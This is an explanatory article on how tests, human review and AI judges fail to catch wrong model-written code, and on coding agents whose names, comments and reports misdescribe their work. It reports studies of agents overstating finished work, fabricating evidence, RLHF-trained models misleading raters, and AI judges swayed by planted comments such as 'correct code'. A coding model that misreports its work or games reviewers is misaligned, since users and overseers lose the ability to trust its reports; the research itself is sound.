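Python's `round` sends a number halfway between two whole numbers to the even one, so 2.5 becomes 2. The shop wanted 3, but the test expects 2 and passes. The model may have made the same mistake in both the function and the test, or it may have run the function and copied the output into the test. Either way, the test checks the function against its own behavior instead of the shop's requirement.

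Hamidi and colleagues measured how often tests miss a fault when a model writes them from the faulty code. They had five models write 233,300 programs for tasks from four benchmarks, half of them from deliberately vague or incomplete prompts, and found 73,785 that were wrong. Most of the faults were easy to expose, so the researchers kept only the 6,066 programs with hard faults, meaning those that were triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. A model then wrote tests for each program with the faulty code in view, and the researchers selected the tests that together ran the most lines or branches, or caught the most deliberately planted faults. These suites triggered 32% to 39% of the hard faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%, because the inputs often produced a wrong answer that the tests recorded as the expected one.

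Hiding the code from the model, so that it saw only the inputs and the task description, raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from about 1% to 29%. The low rates apply to hard faults, and a suite would catch far more of the faults that models usually make. But they are a good reason not to treat a high coverage figure (the share of a program that its tests run) as evidence that the tests would catch a mistake.

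A second model may not provide an independent check either. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that models' errors cluster, while people's are more varied, and that tests built mainly from model output miss many mistakes that people make. Xie and colleagues found 15 test inputs on which more model-written programs gave the same wrong answer than gave the right one. A majority vote among those models would have rejected the correct programs.

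More rigorous checking does not remove the problem if the model decides what to check. Ma, Mikek and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own formal specification and prove that its code met it. It usually succeeded but solved no more tasks than before, with pass rates between 83.8% and 85.6%. The specifications were mostly right about the functions they covered, but 42.5% of them left out part of the behavior the issue required. A model that misses a requirement when writing the code will probably miss it again when writing the tests, the specification or the proof. This would also help explain why Cuadron and Gupta's agents stopped work once their own tests passed, even though the code still had mistakes.

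### The errors that are left

Developers use tests to choose between programs as well as to measure them. An agent revises its code until the tests pass, and companies train models by rewarding them for programs that pass. Both practices remove errors that the tests catch but don't directly target the others, so the tests miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

The SWE-bench figures give a sense of the size of this effect. Of every 1,000 attempts by the 30 agents, about 590 were right, 264 were wrong and rejected, and 146 were wrong and accepted. Suppose that training against these tests corrects nine tenths of the 264 and none of the 146:

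| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 73.6% | 97.4% |
| Wrong overall (*p*) | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| Wrong ones rejected (*d*) | 64.4% | 15.3% |
| Wrong among accepted | 19.8% | 15.0% |

*The "After" column is illustrative.*

The model is much better than before, and a program that passes the tests is somewhat more likely to be right. But the tests now reject only 15% of the wrong programs, no better than a compiler did in some experiments by Biagiola and colleagues. Anyone who still assumed the old value of *d* would conclude that fewer than 2% of the accepted programs were wrong, when the true share is 15%.

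In practice, hidden errors probably decrease too, because a model that learns to handle dates correctly in tested code should also do better in untested code. METR's maintainers accepted more patches from newer models. Their approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference largely disappears when only the leading model of each period is counted. The change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the prediction better, because the newer model passed the tests much more often, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the issue.

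Training can also reward the wrong thing altogether, and models sometimes satisfy tests without doing the task.

### What tests are good for

Despite these faults, tests remove far more wrong programs than compilers do. The SWE-bench tests rejected roughly 60% of the wrong patches, while a TypeScript compiler rejected 6% to 18% of the wrong programs in the experiments by Biagiola and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different. Even crude tests can catch many ordinary mistakes. Xie and colleagues took 26,682 wrong programs that AtCoder had rejected and found that 50 random inputs per problem exposed about 83% of them. The official tests exposed 93.6%, slightly more than any of the five agents' test suites.

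Tests are also cheap and repeatable, and a change made next year has to pass the same tests as one made today. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each SWE-bench task on which their new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed. Two reviewers, human or AI, can disagree about the same patch, but a failing test gives them a particular input and output to discuss, and if the output is wrong, the program is wrong regardless of what they thought of the code.

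Additional tests exposed most of the false passes in these audits. This method works for faults in a program's output, once someone thinks of the right input. LinkedQueue returns the right items every time and falls short only in its speed and structure, so rejecting it would take a different kind of test.

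## Code that looks right to people and to AI judges

People and language models often approve or reject a program by reading it. They look at its names, comments and layout, and sometimes compare it with a known solution. This check also rejects wrong programs at some rate (*d*) and right ones at some rate (*f*). But unlike a compiler or a test suite, a reader takes in much text that has no effect on what the program does. A model can write tidy comments on a wrong program as easily as on a right one, which is why Willison warned that such comments give people false confidence.

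### Resemblance to a known solution

Researchers used to score generated code mainly by how closely its text matched a reference solution. A common measure, BLEU, came from machine translation. It calculates what share of the generated program's single tokens also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, from 0 to 1, reduced if the program is shorter than the reference.

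Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the reference is `return a if a > b else b`. Two candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Single tokens shared | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a if a < b else b` | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.5 |
| `return max(a, b)` | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The candidate that scores 0.5 wrongly returns the smaller number, and the one that scores 0 is correct. Any pass mark low enough to accept the correct program would accept the wrong one too. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) explains that a later measure, CodeBLEU, also compares the structure of the code. That would hardly help here, because the wrong candidate has the same structure as the reference and differs only in one comparison sign.

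*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this also happens with real model output. The paper introduced the HumanEval benchmark and Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later agent of that name). It found that programs certain to disagree with the reference solution on some input often had higher BLEU scores than programs equivalent to it. The paper argued for counting a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, partly because developers judge code that way. Benchmarks without tests continued to use similarity to a reference, but this is little use to developers, who wouldn't need the model's program if they already had a reference solution.

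### Human reviewers

A person reading code can recognize that `max(a, b)` is right without a reference. But people also make mistakes, and training can make a model better at causing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and a wrong answer earns a high rating if it convinces the rater.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people even when nobody intends it. Human evaluators typically had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, and their verdicts were compared with the known answers. The models answered questions about long texts and solved programming problems from the APPS benchmark. RLHF did not make the models better at these tasks, but it made them better at convincing the evaluators.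 The rate at which evaluators approved incorrect output rose by 18.3% for programs and 24.1% for answers about the texts.

Suppose that 40% of a model's programs are wrong, and that reviewers approve every correct program and 30% of the wrong ones. About 17% of the approved programs are then wrong. If training raises the approval rate for wrong programs to 48%, that share rises to about 24%, even though the model writes wrong programs just as often as before.

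The evaluators worked under time pressure, and the models are now more than two years old. Companies also train coding models by rewarding them for passing tests, which should weaken the incentive to please a human rater. The experiment is good evidence that training can make errors harder for people to spot, but it doesn't give a current error rate for professional code review.

The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. The share they rejected wrongly was probably lower, since projects change their standards and sometimes accept bad patches. METR treated the maintainers' verdicts as correct, so its study can't show how many faulty patches the maintainers approved.

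### Complaints about almost-right answers

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which drew 49,009 responses, developers reported that they often encounter code that looks right and isn't. *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026) reports from the survey's AI section that 66% of respondents chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a problem they encounter, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reverses these figures, giving 45% for almost-right answers and 66% for extra time spent fixing them. Both accounts call almost-right answers the most common frustration, which fits 66% better than 45%.

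In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, 48% of those who answered the question about trust in AI output said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 12% did not trust it for most work, and just under 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow describes this as a huge increase in trust, from 31% of respondents to more than 87%, but the answer options had changed since 2025, when people said whether they trusted the accuracy of AI tools. Someone who answered no in 2025 could, without changing their mind, say in 2026 that they trusted output they could check.

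These surveys are better evidence of what annoys developers than of how often their reviews fail. Respondents are not a random sample of developers. Our World in Data points out that people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. The 66% figure also doesn't measure how much generated code is almost right, because a developer who got one such answer all year could choose the same option as one who gets them daily. And developers can report only the faults they notice, so if models became better at making wrong code look right, complaints could fall while the number of wrong programs stayed the same.

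### Comments and names that move a model's verdict

A language model can also review code, in which case researchers call it a judge. The judge receives the task and the code and returns a verdict, without needing tests or a reference solution. Coding agents use judges to rank candidate patches and to decide when to stop or ask for human review.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how much a judge's verdict depends on text that doesn't affect a program's behavior. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 AtCoder problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by people. They removed all the comments and asked several models whether each program was correct. They then made small changes and asked again. One change added the comment "correct code" at the top, and another added two or three comments describing a task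 the program doesn't perform.

| Judge | Programs | No comment | "Correct code" | Comments describe another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 84.7% | 92.2% | 60.5% |
| | Wrong | 36.9% | 49.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Right | 79.7% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| | Wrong | 36.5% | 48.2% | 23.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right | 64.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% |
| | Wrong | 19.3% | 34.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right | 49.0% | 83.3% | 24.5% |
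| | Wrong | 16.5% | 41.9% | 7.0% |

*Share of Python programs that each judge approved.*

The "correct code" comment made every judge approve more programs, both correct and incorrect, but did not make the judges much worse at telling them apart. Claude approved correct programs 45 percentage points more often than incorrect ones without the comment, and 48 points more often with it. For GPT-4o, the gap shrank from 48 points to 43. The extra approvals would matter little if every program carried the same comment, but a judge that compares two models could favor the one that writes more confident comments, even if its code is no better.

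Comments that described a different task made the judges reject many correct programs. Moon and colleagues count each of these rejections as an error, which is fair if the specification covers only what the program does. A user who also expects comments to be true would have good reason to reject such a program, as with LinkedQueue. The approval rates alone can't show whether a judge misread the code or read it correctly and objected to the comments.

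Other changes also affected verdicts, with less justification. When a comment implied that the author was a beginner, GPT-4o approved fewer Python programs, both correct and wrong. Replacing the variable names with 24 random letters made Gemini approve 48% of the wrong Python programs instead of 37%, although most people would find such code harder to read. Adding eight unused functions, which Lee and colleagues would call hallucinations in their own right, raised that figure to 53%.

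Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict, which made it less sensitive to surface changes in the code. The changes moved its verdicts on incorrect programs by 4.1 points on average instead of 8.4, and on correct programs by 4.2 instead of 5.2. But its accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 72% to 67%.

The larger models were not consistently harder to influence than the smaller ones. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do better on such short programs. This is easy to test by adding a comment to a program and seeing whether the verdict changes.

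### Labels and authorship

A judge may also receive information that isn't in the code, such as who wrote it. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed judges a good and a bad candidate for the same task and asked which was better. They attached short notes to the candidates without changing the code. One note said that 90% of developers preferred a candidate's style, another that a well-known model had produced it, and another that it was a refined revision. They also swapped the order of the candidates, so a note favored the good one half the time and the bad one the other half.

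Several of the notes raised the judges' accuracy when they favored the good candidate and lowered it sharply when they favored the other one. The largest shift for the GPT-based judge came from an irrelevant note that one candidate included "rich formatting and engaging trivia". On unit-test writing tasks, this note lowered the judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance. A small general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required form only about 44% of the time.

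A developer can leave such notes out of the prompt, but the summary that a coding agent writes about its own patch is harder to avoid. That summary may describe the patch as thoroughly tested or as an improvement on an earlier draft, so a judge that reads it before the code receives a similar note.

Researchers also worry that models favor their own work. In one of the notes in their experiment, Zhao and colleagues stated that the judge's own model family had generated a candidate. This tests how a judge responds to a claim of authorship, which may be false, rather than whether it recognizes and prefers its own code.

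*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared verdicts on code written by people and by models. Human-written code scored −0.37 on its measure of bias, where a negative number means that judges underrated the code, while every model's code scored above zero. All the judges underrated human code by a statistically significant amount. They favored model-written code in general, not only their own. This may be because model-written code is more familiar to them. It may also be because some judges objected to code elements that weren't defined in the code they were shown, including parts of Java's standard library, and human code may use more of these.

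In that last case, the judge treats a real function as suspect. A researcher who used such a judge to count hallucinated functions would include some that exist.

### Wrong verdicts and bad reasons

Judges also err when nobody has altered the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports that when judges approved incorrect programs, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they missed wrong behavior, such as a function not checking for missing values when its description explicitly asked for this. A person reading quickly could make the same mistake. When judges rejected correct programs, 19% of cases came from misunderstanding what a line of code did, and some rejections were unrelated to correctness.

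Asking a model to review code more carefully doesn't always help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave models precise task descriptions with correct and buggy solutions, using three kinds of prompt. It found that models tend to reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts, such as those requesting an explanation or a proposed fix, can make this worse. A plausible reason is that asking for a fix implies that the code is wrong. The explanations can also be persuasive even when they aren't the real reason for the verdict.

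*Beyond True or False* (2026) examined model-written reports on security vulnerabilities and found that correct verdicts often rested on flawed reasoning. Someone who scores a judge only by its verdicts would count these as successes, but a developer who relied on the reasoning to repair the vulnerability would look in the wrong place.

### When a review adds to a passed test suite

A reader can still notice faults that tests don't cover. LinkedQueue returns every item correctly, but anyone who knows Python can see that it stores them in a list. Chong and colleagues discovered GPT-4o's false passes on FFmpeg by reading the model's code. Readers can also see changes that nobody requested.

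Some evidence also supports using models as judges. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which some judges' verdicts correlated fairly well with human scores, though results varied by task. They also cite a finding that large commercial models were the most reliable judges, while smaller ones often approved incorrect code. Researchers can check a judge against human labels before relying on it, as Dasu, Kundu and Tan did for their benchmark.

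Agreement on a general collection of programs is not enough, however, if the judge will see only code that has already passed its tests. The remaining faults are the ones that tests missed, and they may be harder for a reader as well. The formula for a passed check applies again, with *p* now standing for the share of wrong programs among those that passed, and *d* and *f* measured on those programs alone. Among the SWE-bench patches that Yu and colleagues retested, *p* was 19.8%:

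| Wrong ones the review rejects (*d*) | Right ones it rejects (*f*) | Wrong among those accepted | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 9.2% | 12% |
| 63% | 15% | 9.7% | 49% |
| 30% | 15% | 16.9% | 67% |
| 15% | 15% | 19.8% | 80% |
| 10% | 15% | 20.7% | 86% |

*The values of* d *and* f *are illustrative.*

The row with 63% and 15% uses GPT-4o's rates on the uncommented Python programs. If those rates held for patches that had passed their tests, a review would halve the share of wrong patches, but about half of its objections would be mistaken. The review achieves less as *d* falls. If it rejects the same share of wrong programs as of right ones (*d* = *f*), it does no better than rejecting programs at random, and if *d* is lower than *f*, it does harm.

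This is most likely when the reviewer considers something the tests left out, such as the original request or the algorithm. The reviewer also needs to know the subject and have enough time, unlike many of the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Developers' current habits help a little with subject knowledge, since 67% of respondents who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

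An objection is also more useful if it leads to something others can check, such as an input that makes the program fail, which the project can then add to its tests. If the fault doesn't show up in the output, the reviewer can point to a line, such as `pop(0)` in LinkedQueue.

Finally, the reviewer should work out what the code does before reading the author's description of it. For LinkedQueue, one could delete the comments, give the class a neutral name and ask which data structure holds the items. A reader who answers "a Python list" can compare that with the request for a linked list.

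## Code that is not what the model says it is

The model that wrote LinkedQueue described it as a linked list but implemented it with a Python list. This is a claim mismatch, where a model's names, comments or summary don't match the code it delivered. Programmers rely on such descriptions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a programmer trusted a comment describing behavior the code didn't have.

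### What the false label costs

Each time LinkedQueue removes the front item, Python moves the references to all the remaining items forward one place. Emptying a queue of *n* items therefore takes (*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + ... + 0 = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 moves, which is 3 for 3 items and about 5 billion for 100,000. A real linked list would need only the 100,000 removals, without moving the references to the remaining items.

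LinkedQueue would pass an ordinary test even with 100,000 items, because the oracle looks at the items and ignores the clock. To test the claim about constant time, one has to measure how the running time grows:

```python
from time import perf_counter

def time_to_empty(n):
    queue = LinkedQueue()
    for i in range(n):
        queue.enqueue(i)
    start = perf_counter()
    for _ in range(n):
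        queue.dequeue()
    return perf_counter() - start

growth = time_to_empty(200_000) / time_to_empty(100_000)
```

If each removal takes constant time, twice as many items take about twice as long. LinkedQueue takes about four times as long, because doubling *n* roughly quadruples *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The queue has to be long enough for this to show, since each removal also has a fixed cost that hides the moves in a short queue:

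| Queue doubles from | Growth for a linked list | Growth for LinkedQueue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 items | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 items | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 items | 2.0 | 4.0 |

*Illustrative figures, assuming that the fixed cost of a removal equals the cost of moving 500 references.*

The timing test does not show whether the queue is a linked list. A queue that stored its items in an array could also be fast if it kept a marker for the front and moved it as items left. Each claim in the description therefore needs its own check. Checking the claim about structure means reading the code or running a script that reports the type of `_nodes`, which is `list`.

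A user who notices only that the queue is slow may make the mismatch worse by complaining. According to pornel, agents told that code is slow add fast paths, specialized routines and custom data structures. LinkedQueue could become faster this way while its comments still described nodes it doesn't have.

### A B-tree that queries bypass

In March 2026 the blogger Katana Quant described a much larger case, a language model's rewrite of the database program SQLite. Databases find records quickly with a B-tree, a branching index that narrows the search at each step. The rewrite has a working B-tree, but its query planner, which decides how to find the requested rows, never uses the tree to look up a row by a named primary key (the column that identifies each row, such as `id`). Instead, it goes through the table row by row. In the post's benchmark, 100 lookups took 1,815 milliseconds, compared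 with 0.09 in SQLite, or 20,171 times as long.

The unused tree explains only part of this. By the post's count, the rewrite made 10,000 comparisons, about 14 times the roughly 700 steps a B-tree search would take. If the planner had used the tree and each step had taken as long as a comparison, the lookups would still have taken about 127 milliseconds, some 1,400 times as long as in SQLite. The rest must come from other work, such as operations that the program repeats for every query. The tree would matter more in a larger table. With a million rows, one lookup could need a million comparisons without the tree and about 20 steps with it.

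This single program can't show how often models make such mistakes, but it does show that inspecting the structure can mislead. A reader can see that LinkedQueue has no nodes, but the SQLite rewrite does contain a working B-tree. To find its fault, the reader would have to follow a query through the planner or time lookups as the table grows.

Yang and colleagues found smaller versions of the same fault in records of real programming sessions. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. Another agent added calls to a routine that creates database tables, and reported that this ensured the tables existed. The routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment, so it created no tables.

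### What models claim when a request is impossible

Claim mismatches are easier to count when a request is impossible, because any claim to have satisfied it is false. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 impossible requests by hand. The requests cover six programming languages and fall into three groups:

- Theoretical impossibilities, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data while using a fixed amount of memory.
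- Plausible things that don't exist, such as a Rust package called `serde_ultra`.
- A mixed group that includes misspelled package names and classic problems with a twist.

They also wrote 91 solvable requests as controls, making each one by slightly editing an impossible request, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. Without the controls, a model could have scored perfectly by refusing everything. They gave all the requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered each request once, giving 6,137 responses in total.

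The models wrote ungrounded code in 54% of their responses to impossible requests and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers that did not refuse, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. The rate of ungrounded code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Mistaken refusals were rare, with only one among the 1,547 responses to the controls.

Larger models were much better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at noticing that something did not exist:

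| Model size | Ungrounded code, theoretical impossibilities | Ungrounded code, plausible nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

The rate of ungrounded code also varied with the wording of the request. It was 64% when the request asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user said they were learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of this difference may come from the requests themselves.

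### Code that would run but is falsely described

A judge model then sorted the ungrounded responses by how the problem would become apparent. In 47% of them, the code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist, so an error would expose it. Another 43% were claim mismatches, in which the code could run and only a name, a comment or the explanation was false. In 2%, the code would not parse, and the remaining 8% contained no code.

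The 43% is a share of the hallucinations, not of all responses. The published figures imply that about 24% of the responses to impossible requests were of this kind. The share also depends heavily on what the user asked for:

| Kind of request | Hallucinated responses | Nonexistent thing in the code | False only in its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibility | 1,045 | 4% | 80% |
| Plausible nonexistent thing | 1,297 | 77% | 18% |
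| Typos and other mixed requests | 130 | 78% | 12% |
| Solvable controls | 70 | 73% | 11% |

A different mix of requests would have given a different overall figure. When a user asks for a package that doesn't exist, the model usually writes its name into an install command or an import, where a tool can find it. When a user asks for code that would violate a mathematical theorem, there is no package name to import, so the model can only write real code and say that the code does what the theorem rules out.

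One request relied on a processor storing 64 bytes in a single indivisible step that every core would see at once. The model gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's manual guaranteeing that such a store is indivisible, then built a data structure on that guarantee. Another request was for a fictional index that would search text using a fixed amount of space. The same model credited the method to a mixture of real and invented authors, and redefined "fixed" to exclude the space taken up by the stored data. All 17 models hallucinated on that request.

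Some responses with false claims did not mislead the user. In 19% of all the hallucinations, the model warned that something might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. According to Dasu, Kundu and Tan's figures, about a quarter of the responses that were false only in their claims included such a warning. In about another quarter, the model solved a different problem without saying so, and nearly half were confident fabrications.

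### How far to trust these figures

One of the researchers checked the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, by labeling 138 responses by hand. The judge agreed with 94% of these labels on whether a response was a hallucination, a refusal or correct. It found 42 of the 45 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5 correct responses. The true agreement may be somewhat lower, because the researcher reconsidered every case where the judge disagreed with the original labels, which had been assigned without seeing its verdicts. The judge also agreed with a human on 29 of 30 responses about how a hallucination would show itself. It was less reliable about the model's behavior, such as whether the model had given a warning, with 67% agreement on 42 responses, so the breakdown into warnings, substitutions and confident fabrications is only approximate.

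The experiment has other limits. The judge received a note explaining why each request was impossible, which could have biased it toward the expected verdict. The 12 smaller models were compressed and the 5 larger ones were not, so compression may explain some of the apparent effect of size. Dasu, Kundu and Tan tested no closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they did not give the models the tools a coding agent would use to look up a package.

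Developers mostly ask for things that are possible. LinkedQueue was a solvable request, so the controls are the closest comparison. Only 70 of the 1,547 control responses were hallucinations, and about 8 of those were false only in their claims, or roughly one control response in 200. But the judge could easily have missed a case like LinkedQueue, because according to its notes for the controls, the correct response was working code, and it had no separate label for ordinary bugs.

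### Pull requests that describe other changes

A coding agent often submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project with a written description for reviewers. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 406 of the descriptions, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

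Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 pull requests with partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by type. In 45% of these the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, in 22% it left out significant changes, and in 19% it was generic or unfinished text. Some of the claimed changes may have been plans, since a description written before the work begins becomes false if the agent never does the work or never updates the text. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all, and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

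Projects accepted 28% of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. An abandoned pull request is likely to have both a misleading description and nothing worth accepting, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers rejected changes because they noticed false descriptions. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234.

Gong and colleagues found the inconsistencies with a simple score that compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed, checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions were modified, and compares its wording with the type of task. On 600 pull requests that people had labeled, the score found 55% of the clearly misleading descriptions, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were misleading. If these rates held for the whole collection, about 2.4% of the descriptions would be highly inconsistent.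 But the score could hardly detect a case like LinkedQueue, because the description "adds a linked-list queue" mentions the right kind of file, has about the right length and suits a new feature.

Two other studies found that agents describe their changes about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how similar descriptions were in meaning to the code changes, and agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents wrote better messages than people for individual commits (the separate steps of a change), scoring 0.72 against 0.68, but were slightly worse at summarizing whole pull requests.

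These results are good evidence that agents usually describe the right subject, but weak evidence that the descriptions are true, because text about linked nodes is similar in meaning to code full of the word "node", whatever data structure the code uses. Pham and Ghaleb's measure for whole pull requests compares the summary with the commit messages, so if an agent makes the same false claim in both, the two will still agree.

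### Reports of finished work

Yang and colleagues compared the claims in 435 agent reports with the preceding conversation and tool output, which recorded what the agents had done. The reports came from real sessions that developers had agreed to share. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

This is far higher than the 1.7% for pull requests, but the two figures measure different things. A report makes several claims and counts as unfaithful if any one of them is. The error rates that Yang and colleagues give for their detection tool imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful. They also count a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond what the record supports, even if it might be true. For example, an agent that has only checked that a program compiles may report that a button now works. Yang and colleagues read every claim, whereas Gong and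 colleagues' score is based only on rough features of the text.

One report from this sample resembles the LinkedQueue case. The agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. Both are ordinary ways to show a long list, and either would pass a test that checked only whether more entries could be loaded.

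To see what kinds of false claim are common, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave an unsupported technical explanation. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, which the tests could not detect, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed.

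Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took very long.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a larger collection of 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This figure is a share of the episodes, not of all agents' reports, and it excludes false claims that developers never noticed. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems overall became less frequent per message. However, when Tang and colleagues analyzed code editors and command-line tools separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either.

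Yang and colleagues took their sessions from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses in that collection, so the 37% mainly describes Claude models from the first months of 2026, as used by developers willing to publish their sessions. Later models made similar mistakes in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. All nine unsupported reports in this part of the benchmark claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success. Agents therefore seem much more reliable when they admit that something is unfinished than when they claim to have finished,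 although these numbers are small.

Software can find many of these claims if it has a record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the agent's actions. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they only asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and missed the infinite scroll. The team that designed the detector's categories also supplied the labels for this comparison, which may favor the detector. Some of the detector's alarms were too strict. It flagged a claim that an install command had created a certain file because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there, although the command normally creates it.

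### Fixing the code or fixing the sentence

A bug is a fault in the code, but a claim mismatch can sometimes be fixed without changing what the code does. If the user only wanted a queue for a small script, renaming `LinkedQueue` to `ListQueue` and correcting its comments would be enough, because the code was acceptable and only its description was false. If the user asked for a linked list, as in the original example, the code has to change.

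The same holds for agents' reports. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection created 4 to-do files next to 6 existing ones and reported that there were now 14. The files were fine, so only the number needed correcting. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository had to upload it again. The SQLite rewrite also needs new code, because a note that lookups by primary key are slow would not help anyone who needs a fast database.

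LinkedQueue's comments count as hallucinations even on the narrow definition, whichever repair it needs. The report of 14 files is harder to classify. It might be a fabrication, but it looks more like an addition error, which people also make. On the broad definition, whether LinkedQueue is a hallucination depends on the request. If the user had asked only for a queue, it would be one only if the request implicitly called for a truthful description.

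### When a false claim is a deception

Calling a false claim deceptive implies that the model in some sense represented the truth but stated something else, not just that somebody believed the claim. The finished code and the model's report rarely show whether it did. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the conversation in 48% of the episodes with inaccurate reports.

Some mismatches may arise because the model writes the description before the code. In LinkedQueue, the class name and the opening description come before any working code, so "built as a linked list" was closer to a plan that the model then failed to follow than to a false description. This explanation is weaker for `# link a new node at the tail`, which follows the call to `append` on the same line. It doesn't apply to an agent's final report, which comes after the code is finished and the tools have returned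 their results.

An agent's later admission of error is also weak evidence that it represented the truth when it wrote its report. In Yang and colleagues' 339 cases, the agents conceded that their claims were wrong or unsupported only after a user objected, and in several cases only after they looked at the files again. This shows that the agents could find the truth, but they may not have done so until after the objection. A model may also concede simply because a user has objected.

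A report that contradicts something the agent had just read is better evidence. In *AgentSWE*, Qwen3.6 described the research agent it had built as complete and validated, with all its citations leading to real sources, although the benchmark's feedback one round earlier had reported no matching citations. The model may have failed to use that feedback, as models also do with instructions. The faked browser test that Dan Luu got from Codex is more suspicious, because it is harder to construct false evidence by overlooking something.

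Training could also produce misleading reports even if the model has no representation of the truth. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. If training rewards confident reports in the same way, models will write more of them even when they have no information about whether the work succeeded, and the false ones would mislead users just as lies would.

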